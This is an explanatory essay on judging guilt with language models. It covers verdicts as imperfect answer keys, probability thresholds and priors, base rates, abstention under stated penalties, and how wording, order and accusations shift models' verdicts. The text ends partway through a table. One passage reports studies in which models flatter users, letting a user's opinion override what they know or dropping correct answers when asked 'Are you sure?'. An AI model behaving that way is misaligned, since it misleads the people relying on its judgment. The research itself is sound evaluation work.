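In the hundred imagined cases, we assumed that we knew who was guilty. Real tests usually treat the court's verdict as the correct answer. That is right when the model is forecasting the verdict, but the verdict is only a substitute when the question is whether the man took the phone.

Nobody knows how often courts convict innocent people or acquit guilty ones. Researchers used an anonymous survey of people entering one American state's prisons to estimate that about 6% of their convictions were wrongful, ranging from 2% for drink-driving to 40% for rape. The estimate relies on prisoners' own reports, although the researchers tried to detect implausible claims. Another estimate, based on how often American judges and juries agreed about the same trials, is that jury verdicts were correct at most 87% of the time in a sample that may not be typical.

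If a court convicts 950 of 1,000 defendants and acquits the other 50, and the 6% figure for wrongful convictions applies, 57 of the convicted are innocent. A model that reproduces every verdict would score 100% against those verdicts, with a false guilty rate of zero, even though it labelled 57 innocent people guilty. If all 50 acquitted defendants are innocent, its actual false guilty rate is 57 out of 107 innocent defendants, or 53%. The rate is higher if some of the 50 are guilty. If 2% of convictions were wrongful, the minimum would be 28%.

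Calibration is affected in the same direction, but less. Suppose the model gives each of the 1,000 defendants a 95% probability of guilt. Its calibration error against the verdicts is zero. The number really guilty is between 893, if every acquittal was correct, and 943, if every acquitted person was guilty. The model therefore overstates the probability of guilt by about one to six percentage points, and a model with more accurate probabilities would look underconfident when measured against the verdicts.

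These errors are not random, so a larger dataset would not average them out. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that, among American exonerations, perjury or a false accusation contributed to 64.7% of the wrongful convictions and official misconduct to 61.6%, with many cases involving more than one cause. If the waiter lied about the man with the phone and the court believed him, the lie would appear in the judgment as a fact, and the verdict would follow from it. A model reading that judgment would have good reason to give a high probability of guilt, and the test would count its answer as correct.

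The answer key should therefore match the question. If the question is whether a file establishes every element of theft, lawyers can label the file itself, as Wang and colleagues had them do, without deciding what happened. If the question is whether the man took the phone, a tester needs cases in which evidence from outside the trial, such as DNA or a complete recording, later settled the matter. There are few such cases, and they may not resemble those in which no better evidence ever emerged.

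## Deciding how sure is sure enough

Suppose the 67% probability that the man with the phone committed theft is well calibrated. Someone still has to decide whether 67% is enough to call him a thief, and the answer depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability that he is guilty, *C1* the cost of convicting him if he is innocent, and *C2* the cost of acquitting him if he is guilty. A conviction is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C1*. The expected cost of an acquittal is *p* × *C2*. A conviction costs no more than an acquittal when

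(1 − *p*) × *C1* ≤ *p* × *C2*, which means *p* ≥ *C1* ÷ (*C1* + *C2*)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives the same threshold from the odds of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which roughly matches the civil standard of proof. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. With a 67% probability of guilt, the man would lose a civil claim over the phone, but a criminal court should acquit him.

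Writers have long disagreed about the right ratio of false acquittals to false convictions. Volokh (1997), in *n Guilty Men*, opens with Abraham bargaining with God, who agrees to spare all of Sodom for the sake of fifty righteous people. Jeong and Lee defend a high ratio by arguing that a false conviction, unlike a false acquittal, is irreversible. Nobody can give back years spent in prison, but court procedure generally makes convictions easier to reverse than acquittals. British courts quashed the convictions of Hallam and Nealon, whereas the Covenant forbids a second trial after a final acquittal. The argument works better for a program that only flags files, because a prosecutor can usually reopen a file.

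A court that uses a threshold of 0.91 won't necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent one it convicts, because the ratio also depends on how strong the cases are. If 1,000 defendants each had a 95% probability of guilt, the court would convict them all, including about 50 innocent people, and free nobody who was guilty. If each had an 85% probability, it would free them all, including about 850 guilty people. A threshold of 0.5 produces the fewest mistakes overall. Raising it reduces wrongful convictions, the worse kind of mistake, but increases the total number of mistakes.

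Scholars also dispute whether the threshold should rise with the seriousness of the charge. A wrongful murder conviction is worse than a wrongful theft conviction, but freeing a murderer is also worse than freeing a thief. If both harms rise by the same proportion, the threshold stays the same.

The verdict can also depend on whether the threshold applies to each element or to the whole charge. If each of the five elements of theft has a 95% probability and they are independent, each passes the threshold of 0.91, but the probability of all five is only 77%, so the whole charge fails. Philosophers call this the conjunction paradox, because common-law courts seem to treat a charge as proved once each element is proved. One reply is to judge the complete account against all the evidence at once. Elements are also often not independent. If the man lied about where he got the phone, for example,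 both dishonesty and an intention to keep it become more likely. A user who has a model score each element separately should also ask for the probability that all of them are true.

### Where the probability starts

The threshold says how high *p* must be, but *p* itself depends on where the calculation begins. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

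posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent.

Suppose there is no footage, and the waiter's description of the thief fits the man. If the description would fit the real thief 80% of the time and an innocent customer 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 40. The probability that he is guilty then depends heavily on the prior probability.

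| Starting point | Prior odds | Probability of guilt after the description |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt and innocence equally likely | 1 to 1 | 98% |
| One of 100 people who were in the café | 1 to 99 | 29% |
| One of 100,000 people in the town | 1 to 99,999 | 0.04% |
| Certainly innocent | 0 | 0% |

Only the first row passes Blackstone's threshold. The presumption of innocence cannot require the last row because, as Schachtman (2013) points out in *What Bayesian prior should a jury have?*, no amount of evidence could then change the jury's mind.

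Richard Posner, an American judge known for applying economics to law, defended the first row, arguing that an unbiased fact-finder should start with even odds. Friedman, in *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds*, objects that even odds are arbitrary and contradict the presumption. He imagines an urn of red, powder-blue and royal-blue balls in unknown numbers. Someone who treats all possibilities as equally likely gives red a probability of one half if the options are red and blue, but one third if the two blues count separately. In the phone case, the probability of theft is one half if the options are that he stole it or didn't, but one third if they are that he stole it, borrowed it or mistook it for his own, although nobody has learned anything new.

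Treating the man at the start as one among all possible suspects avoids this problem when the question is who took the phone, but it is less useful when the question is whether anyone committed a crime. If footage shows the man taking the phone and only his intention is in doubt, the number of other customers is irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that priors based on demographic information would make some innocent people easier to convict than others on the same evidence.

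Some courts and scholars refuse to give a number. In *State v. Skipper*, a criminal case in which paternity amounted to guilt, the Connecticut Supreme Court observed that Bayes' rule needs a prior probability of guilt and held that "its use is inconsistent with the presumption of innocence". *On Rational Jurisprudence* (2022) starts from that ruling.

Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, reaches a similar position with a different argument. He thinks the presumption concerns proof, and requires jurors only to accept that they have not yet seen any. Jurors can easily accept that because it is true, whereas they probably cannot make themselves believe the defendant is innocent without evidence. They also never have to decide whether the defendant did it, only whether the prosecution has proved it. Laudan cites a standard instruction to presume innocence until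 the jury is satisfied of guilt. This would be odd as a statement of belief, since a juror's belief should shift gradually as evidence arrives, but it makes sense as a statement about proof, because the prosecution's case can remain unproved until the last witness.

Laudan thinks jurors should also disregard the fact that somebody thought the defendant guilty enough to put on trial. A commenter on his article gives a good Bayesian reason for this. A juror who raises the probability of guilt because of the charge, and raises it again on hearing the evidence that led to the charge, has counted the same evidence twice. This double counting is one danger of starting from the conviction rate.

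*On Rational Jurisprudence* proves that if a juror would not convict without testimony but would convict after hearing some, a prior and a threshold can always describe that juror's decisions. Verdicts alone therefore cannot show whether a juror, or a model, has the right prior, but they can show whether it convicts without evidence. The small model Qwen3-8B did, accepting about 94% of bare accusations.

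Laudan's reading specifies what to demand of a model before it is given evidence, but calculating a probability of guilt still requires a starting probability, or prior. The safest course is to try several. In *State v. Boyd*, a paternity case, an expert testified that only one unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's genes. With a likelihood ratio that high, the probability of paternity passes 90% for any prior above about 0.8%, so people who disagree widely about the prior can agree on the result. The waiter's description is much weaker evidence, and a model that reports 98% based on it has in effect assumed a 50% prior that the man was the thief.

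### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

Some philosophers think a probability of guilt can be accurate and very high without justifying a conviction. In an example by Charles Nesson, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill the only guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. The prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random. The probability that he is guilty is 99%, well above Blackstone's threshold, yet most people think a court should acquit him. If the court convicted him, it would have to convict all 100 on the same evidence, knowing that one was innocent.

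L. Jonathan Cohen's version uses the civil standard of proof. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with these numbers as their only evidence. The probability that he did not pay is 501 in 1,000, but it would be strange if the organisers could win against him, and by the same argument against everyone else in the stands.

The boldest reply from defenders of numerical thresholds is that the intuition against convicting on statistics alone is a prejudice. They argue that courts already convict on the word of eyewitnesses, who are often wrong, so it is hard to see why courts should reject a more reliable statistic. Accepting sound statistics would improve accuracy, but few scholars are willing to convict the prisoner.

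Another reply is that a court should lower the probability when a party fails to produce evidence that a proper investigation would have found. This may resolve the rodeo case if the organisers could have issued tickets. It doesn't help with the prisoners, because no more evidence exists in that example.

A third reply is to use the likelihood ratio instead of the probability of guilt. The prosecutor could present the same figure of 99 in 100 against any prisoner, guilty or innocent, so the ratio is 1 and the figure is not evidence against this prisoner in particular. Christian Dahlman argues that on plausible assumptions the ratio is well above 1. He objects instead that such convictions give nobody a reason to obey the law, since a prisoner who knows that the court will convict everyone in the yard gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

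The objection to convicting on statistics cannot apply to all statistics, because some American appellate courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match and an estimate of how rare the profile was. But in those cases the sample came from the crime scene, and it probably would not have matched the defendant if someone else had left it.

A user can therefore check a model's reasons by asking whether the facts it cites would be any different if the man had meant to return the phone. The model might argue that he meant to keep it because most people who take a stranger's phone do, but that would be true whatever he intended. The fact that he switched the phone off is better evidence, because he might not have done so if he had meant to return it. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics*, the classic attack on numerical methods in court, that these methods conflict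 too much with other values to be used generally, even if they made trials more accurate. Someone can reject a conviction that uses no evidence about the defendant without accepting Tribe's broader view.

### What an "innocent" label is worth

A court where nearly every defendant is guilty is in one way like the prison yard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 defendants are innocent, and a program judges them all with a false guilty rate of 16.69% and a false acquittal rate of 31.29%, the rates Qwen-2.5-7B had with a simulated defence lawyer.

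| | Labelled guilty | Labelled innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 680 | 310 | 990 |
| Innocent | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 682 | 318 | 1,000 |

The program correctly labels 8 of the 10 innocent people, but it labels 318 people "innocent" in total, so only 2.6% of those labels are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds of innocence are 1 to 99, and an innocent person is about 2.7 times (83.31 ÷ 31.29) as likely as a guilty one to get the label.

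The share of "innocent" labels that are correct depends heavily on the mix of cases. On the South Korean judgments that produced these error rates, where courts had acquitted 62% of the defendants, about 81% of the "innocent" labels were correct. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure to a prosecutor's office where under 3% of such labels would be correct.

If the labels were used as verdicts for these 990 guilty and 10 innocent defendants, they would free 310 guilty people and convict about 2 innocent ones. Jeong and Lee defend the trade-off because the rate of false guilty labels fell by more than the rate of false acquittals rose. But because so few of the defendants are innocent, the program protects about 7 more innocent people than the same prompt without a lawyer, while freeing about 211 more guilty ones. That is a good exchange only if a false conviction is at least 31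 times as bad as a false acquittal.

If a court uses the 99% base rate as its prior, a defendant whom the program labels innocent still has a 97.4% probability of guilt. That is above Blackstone's threshold, so a court following the formula would convict him anyway. It would convict all 1,000 defendants without examining the evidence in any case. The arithmetic is correct, so this result is a strong reason not to base the prior for one defendant's verdict on the record of other defendants.

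The same label is much more useful as a warning. A lawyer who rereads the 318 flagged files will come across 8 of the 10 innocent people, whereas 318 files chosen at random would contain about 3. The threshold formula still applies, but the errors being compared are different. If missing an innocent person is 100 times as bad as rereading a guilty person's file, a file is worth rereading whenever the chance of innocence is at least 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The flagged files are well above this threshold, at 2.6%. The others are below it, at 0.24%, but still contain about 2 innocent people, so nobody should treat the lack of a warning as further evidence of guilt. Lawyers who find 37 false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully.

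### "Not proved" as a third answer

Calling the 318 people "innocent" was part of the problem. "Not proved" would have described many of them more fairly and been less misleading about the guilty ones. *'Not Guilty'* (Laudan, 2016) makes a similar complaint about courts. With a threshold of around 90% and only two verdicts, "not guilty" covers everyone from a person who was plainly elsewhere to one who is 85% likely to have committed the crime.

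A few legal systems have had more than one kind of acquittal. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (Ross, 2024) describes two examples. Scotland's "not proven" verdict freed the accused just as "not guilty" did, but could carry a different social meaning. Israel has a separate acquittal on the basis of doubt. A court that uses such a verdict leaves suspicion on someone it has failed to convict. A model that helps a user understand a case file has less reason to avoid this middle category, as long as the user remembers that "not proved" still means an acquittal.

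With three labels, a user needs two thresholds. The user might accept "guilty" when the probability of guilt is 0.91 or above, "innocent" when it is 0.1 or below, and "not proved" in between. The man with the phone, at 0.67, would be labeled "not proved".

A probability of 50% may reflect strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. Cohen raised this objection to probabilistic accounts of proof. By the rules of probability, if a rumour makes it only 10% likely that a suspect was in a bar, it must be 90% likely that he was not, yet the rumour is hardly strong evidence that he was somewhere else. The usual reply is to judge the rumour by its likelihood ratio, which may be close to 1 in either direction. Because the probability doesn't show which kind of case it is, a label of "not proved" should come with its reason, such as the missing end of the footage.

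### Whether models abstain when mistakes cost more

If a user tells a model that a false accusation would do great harm, the model should abstain (decline to choose a label) more often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on exam questions in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), using ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. If the penalty is *λ*, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the probability of being right is more than *λ* ÷ (1 + *λ*). A penalty of 10 therefore gives Blackstone's threshold of 0.91, and a penalty of 100 gives 0.99.

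The models kept answering almost every question. On the hardest test, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, so it should usually have abstained. Its decisions matched what the rule required at its stated confidence only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the rule themselves, using the confidence each model had stated. Every model's score on that test improved. GPT-5-mini's score, divided by one plus the penalty to make scores comparable, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. An outside threshold stops a model from answering when its stated confidence is too low, but it cannot correct overconfidence.

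Other experiments suggest that models do have thresholds, though not necessarily the ones users set. Kumaran and colleagues used the relationship between confidence and abstention to estimate the confidence level at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the large models in that study abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%. Four leading models in another study also abstained more at higher thresholds, but scored worse than if they had always abstained.

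Moon tested smaller open models and found that the wording of the options affected abstention far more than the stakes did. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A user who gives such a model "not proved" as an option might get that reply for nearly every file and mistake it for caution.

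*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model abstains on the right questions by letting it abstain and then making it guess anyway. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence, and added principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of factual questions. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. When the prompt only told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it gave just 47% of the right ones. A stated reward for abstaining can therefore help, but the model still fell short of the rule these payoffs imply, which is to answer only when the probability of being right is at least 0.7. About 65% of the answers it gave were right.

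These were factual and exam questions with known answers, and a disputed intention may be harder to judge. But the same two-step test would work on case files. After each "not proved", a tester can make the model choose between "guilty" and "innocent", then check whether it had abstained mainly on files where an element of the crime was missing or on files that were merely long or unpleasant.

For now, users are probably safer asking the model for a probability and applying the threshold themselves than telling it how bad each kind of error would be and trusting it to act accordingly. Training has not reliably solved the problem either. Moon fine-tuned one open model to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 90%.

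## Testing whether wording, order or an accusation changes the answer

Moon's instruction to keep replies short made the model answer far more questions, though it had nothing to do with whether the model could answer them correctly. This is an extreme case of framing sensitivity, in which wording, order or role changes the answer while the facts stay the same. If judgments of guilt are this sensitive, the man with the phone could be "probably guilty" or "probably innocent" depending on how someone writes up his case.

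To find out whether wording, order or an accusation changes a model's answer, a tester has to change the case and compare the answers. A single answer cannot show this, and the model's explanation may not either. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), models chose between pairs of texts labelled as new (2025) or old (1950). Swapping the labels changed some of the verdicts, but none of the explanations mentioned the labels.

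### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the café file contains two pieces of evidence about the man's intention: messages in which he offers the phone for sale, and footage of him walking back to the café while he rings the number marked "Home". A tester writes two versions of the file with the same sentences, changing only which evidence comes first. The order should make no difference. If the messages multiply the odds of guilt by six and the footage divides them by three, the odds double either way.

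The tester runs each version many times and measures the shift in the average probability or rating, along with the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that differ from the verdict on the original text. A larger shift doesn't always produce more flips. If the threshold for a guilty verdict is 91%, a shift from 90% to 92% flips the verdict, but a shift from 60% to 70% does not. A low flip rate also doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since a program that always answers "guilty" has a flip rate of zero. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), which compares each model with its own answers to the unedited text, points out that a flip rate measures stability, not correctness.

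Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 questions based on real disputes. The models sometimes named a different winner when asked the same question again, even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Newer models differ widely in how often they do this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%.

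Variation between runs can look like an effect of the edit. If a model answers "guilty" in 70% of runs on the same file, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% of the time. A tester who runs each version once may therefore see a flip that the edit did not cause. Testers usually guard against this by measuring the noise floor, the rate at which the model's answers differ between runs on unchanged text. It also helps to check the direction of the flips, because random flips towards guilt and towards innocence should roughly balance over many runs, while an edit that matters usually changes the overall share of guilty verdicts.

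Running one case many times provides little evidence about other cases. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, notes that the margin of error can be more than three times larger once the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, so that differences in question difficulty do not obscure the result. The same reasoning applies when comparing two versions of a case file.

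### Putting the incriminating evidence last

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) applied this method to judgments of guilt, using six real Polish criminal cases, simplified and translated into English. Each case began with the charges, followed by a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence, in either order. The model rated the probability that the defendant committed the crime from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), without giving an explanation. In about half of the trials, it also gave an interim rating after the first part. The researchers ran 720 separate trials for each model and each set of instructions.

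The human figures come from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (Wojciechowski, White and colleagues, 2025), in which Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training rated the same cases. The table shows the average final rating.

| | One rating, incriminating part first | One rating, incriminating part last | With interim rating, incriminating part first | With interim rating, incriminating part last |
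|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

With a single rating, putting the incriminating part last raised GPT-4o's average by 1.23 points, compared with 0.84 for people and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. Ratings varied so much from case to case that a slightly different mix of cases in the two groups could have produced the small GPT-5.2 difference. But when Bessis and colleagues accounted for the differences between cases and combined both rating procedures, they found a clear order effect in GPT-5.2. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the pattern in either model.

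The 720 trials give precise results for these six cases, but six is a small sample, and the effect might be larger or smaller in a long case file. Reversing the evidence also changes how close each part is to the question, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the argument's order from the effect of each part's position in the prompt. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2, and the improvement over GPT-4o suggests that the effect may have shrunk further in them.

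The interim rating affected people and models differently. People moved further towards whichever part came last, so their final rating fell when that part was exonerating and rose when it was incriminating. GPT-4o's final rating rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's final rating hardly changed when the exonerating part came last, but rose by 0.33 points when the incriminating part did. Bessis and colleagues suggest that a model may anchor on its own earlier rating, or that any extra question might have the same effect. Asking a neutral question halfway through would help distinguish these explanations.

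Other human studies suggest that the order effect is not universal. In an experiment with 159 people, Qiao and Lagnado found no order effect when people gave one judgment at the end, but later evidence carried more weight when people gave judgments step by step. Engel, Glöckner and Timme explain in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* that either early or late evidence could have more influence, because a first impression may affect how people interpret the evidence that follows, or the last item may settle an ambiguous case.

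These results are relevant to any procedure that asks a model for a provisional verdict. Jeong and Lee's method asks for one before the simulated defence lawyer argues, and the defence argument comes just before the final verdict. Some of the defence argument's effect could therefore come from its position. A tester could check this by putting the same argument at the start.

Instructions meant to improve the models' judgment did not reliably reduce the order effect. Bessis and colleagues told the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating from the case. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced its average order effect of about 1.5 points by 0.32. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled its order effect, adding 0.39 points. The expert role made no reliable difference to the order effect in either model.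 None of these prompts let the models write out their reasoning before answering, so the experiment does not show whether that would have helped.

### Changing who tells the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, studied moral blame on a much larger scale. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or said that they needed more information. Another model then edited the posts, and the four models judged them again.

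| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Trivial edit, such as adding a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| One persuasive addition | 10.8% |
| First-person retelling without the forum's vocabulary | 21.3% |
| Third-person retelling without the forum's vocabulary | 27.3% |

The average noise floor was 8.3%, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits had little effect beyond ordinary variation. But 8.3% is a slightly high baseline for this comparison, because the noise floor counts a case as unstable if any of three runs differed, while the models judged each edited post only once. A single new run of the original post would have disagreed with the majority verdict in fewer than 8.3% of cases, so even trivial edits may have had some effect.

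The retellings clearly exceeded the noise floor, but they changed more than the point of view. The original posts were already in the first person, yet the first-person retelling flipped more than a fifth of verdicts. A typical edit replaced "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviation for "Am I the asshole") with "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" Much of the effect probably comes from removing the forum's language, because that language may signal that the forum's usual verdict is expected. The third-person version, which called the narrator "the main person", flipped somewhat more.

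Across all the edits to the posts, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. Verdicts were also more likely to flip when the model had given varying answers to the unedited post, so repeating the original case gives some warning that an edit may change the verdict.

The layout of the prompt also affected verdicts. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer usually puts them, changed 22.5%. Asking for open-ended advice without a list of verdicts changed 55%, although another model had to infer the verdict from the reply. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts and so included many more borderline cases. Four models that reason before answering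 also changed their verdicts with the layout. A chatbot's answer may therefore differ from a published benchmark result because of the prompt as well as the model.

### Persuasion can add evidence

The persuasive additions are harder to interpret, because some of them could reasonably change a verdict. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" describes a pattern of behaviour, and "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" gives the opinion of people who may know things the post leaves out. Additions like the second, in which other people blamed the narrator, increased the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the models may have been responding properly to new information, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake here.

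Adding a sentence of self-justification had a much smaller effect, and it backfired, raising the share of verdicts that only the narrator was at fault by 1.9 percentage points over all the cases. One man described questioning his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. When his story ended with his original question, three of the four models returned a verdict that no one was at fault. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced that question, three models blamed him. His belief in his innocence is weak evidence about whether he was overbearing, though it might suggest that he had not listened to her.

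Testers can separate the effect of evidence from that of rhetoric by varying how much an added statement should count. "My friends say he stole it" should change the answer less if the friends have heard only the owner's side. If it changes the answer equally with or without that detail, the model is probably responding to the accusation regardless of what the friends know.

The user's opinion needs the same check. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews experiments in which a user's opinion overrode the model's learned knowledge, especially when the user wrote in the first person, and in which asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers. A user who writes "I think he did it" adds little evidence against the man with the phone, unless that user was in the café.

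### A bad smell before the case

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models and GPT-4.1 moral questions preceded by short stories with no plausible bearing on blame. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a foul smell).

The unpleasant stories tended to make the small models harsher. On 500 everyday situations, they raised Qwen3-4B's average probability of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points compared with no story, and by more than 15 compared with a neutral story, which controls for the effect of adding any text. In a separate test where models chose between two actions, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30 points on average, but neutral and pleasant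 stories lowered it too. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change when it judged other people's behaviour. Leading models may be largely unaffected by this kind of distraction, but the evidence comes from only one of them.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect worse for two of them. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In one example, Qwen3-4B reasoned that an unpleasant experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, and used this to predict how the user would act.

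*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on reasoning to keep judgments stable. It tested how models rated blame and punishment in legal vignettes, mainly about negligence. Steering models towards anger tended to raise both ratings when the models reasoned first. Without reasoning, the ratings sometimes rose less, stayed the same or fell.

### When one player accuses another

An accusation is evidence only to the extent that the accuser is likely to know the truth and tell it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* using Werewolf, a game in which two of seven players are secretly wolves and the others try to identify them by discussion. Language models played 200 games. Yang and colleagues collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, and showed them to models placed in the position of a villager.

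Each model first rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then read the message and reported how far its belief had moved. The test covered 40 versions of open models, counting some models twice, with and without reasoning. Suspicion of the target rose by an average of 0.98 after a direct accusation from a villager and 0.74 after one from a wolf, even though a wolf has an obvious motive to mislead. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser, by 0.51 when the accuser was a villager and 0.34 when it was a wolf. Accusing someone is a poor reason to suspect a wolf less, because a wolf loses nothing by doing it.

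Trust in the accuser made a large difference. When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf. The model could not see who was a wolf, so the similar shifts are not in themselves irrational. But accusations from trusted wolves had about the same effect whether they were true or false, which shows that the models did little to check them against the rest of the game. The larger open models did better with accusers they distrusted, and became slightly less suspicious of a target when a distrusted wolf made the accusation.

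Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of six leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol. After a wolf directly accused a target, these models rated the target slightly less suspicious and the wolf more suspicious. However, messages from wolves they trusted still raised their suspicion of the target by 0.81. The researchers showed every model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored its answer, and a game built around accusations may exaggerate the influence of accusations.

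In a criminal case, the trusted accuser is likely to be a police officer or a prosecutor. "The police say he stole it" may therefore affect a model's answer more than "another customer says he stole it", even if the police are only repeating what the customer told them. Nobody has tested this exact comparison, but it would be easy to do.

### Defendants who make a statement

Wu's dataset, JuryBench, tests the effect of a defendant's plea to the jury. The 20 models playing jurors made 432,000 decisions. Wu scored each verdict for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15, so that the scores would reflect a change from murder to manslaughter as well as an acquittal. On average, the pleas lowered Gemini 3 Flash's scores by 0.55 points and raised Qwen3's by 0.59.

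Each simulated juror decided each version of a case only once, so some changes in verdict between versions must be random variation. GPT-5.5 gave a lighter verdict in 8.8% of decisions and a heavier one in 9.0%, about what random variation would produce, although real effects in opposite directions could also balance out this way. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became lighter nearly three times as often as they became heavier, which is hard to explain by chance.

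Wu also examined whether a statement's emotional force and remorse, as rated by a lawyer, went with harsher or lighter verdicts. Emotional force went with lighter verdicts in a modest majority of models, but with harsher ones in some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse went with lighter verdicts from DeepSeek V4 and harsher ones from Grok, and made no clear difference in about half of the models. Among the 12 human volunteers, emotional force went with slightly lighter verdicts and remorse with slightly harsher ones.

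A defendant's statement may backfire because it gives the juror new evidence. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 acquitted without the statement and convicted with it. In explaining the conviction, the juror dismissed the defendant's "charismatic speech" but also relied on the defendant's admission. A fair test of emotion alone would compare a plain statement with an emotional one that contains the same claims and admissions.

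The defendant's background had a more consistent effect. For each case, GPT-5.4 wrote two defendants who faced the same evidence but differed in traits such as race, wealth and education. One matched a common stereotype and the other contradicted it. GPT-5.4 also scored each background by whether it would appeal more to conservative or liberal jurors, and an expert trained in sociology checked the scores. Wu multiplied this score by the juror's own political score to measure how well the two matched. In a substantial majority of models, a good match went with a more favourable change after the statement, and no model showed a significant effect in the other direction. One juror played by GPT-5 Mini wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion". Conservative jurors also gave harsher verdicts than liberal ones, with or without a statement.

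These results show how models play partisan jurors, which is useful to a lawyer rehearsing a trial. They are weaker evidence of how a model answers as itself, because the prompt gave each juror a biography and told the model, "Your role background may affect your decision." The two defendants also gave different statements, so differences that appeared after the statements may not be due to background alone.

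### A test for one case

A reader can apply the method to a single case with a chatbot and a spreadsheet. The café file might contain footage of the man taking the phone, messages offering it for sale, and footage of him walking back. The question should stay the same throughout: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that he took the phone and meant to keep it?"

| Version | Change to the file | Expected result |
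|---|---|---|
| A | None | Baseline |
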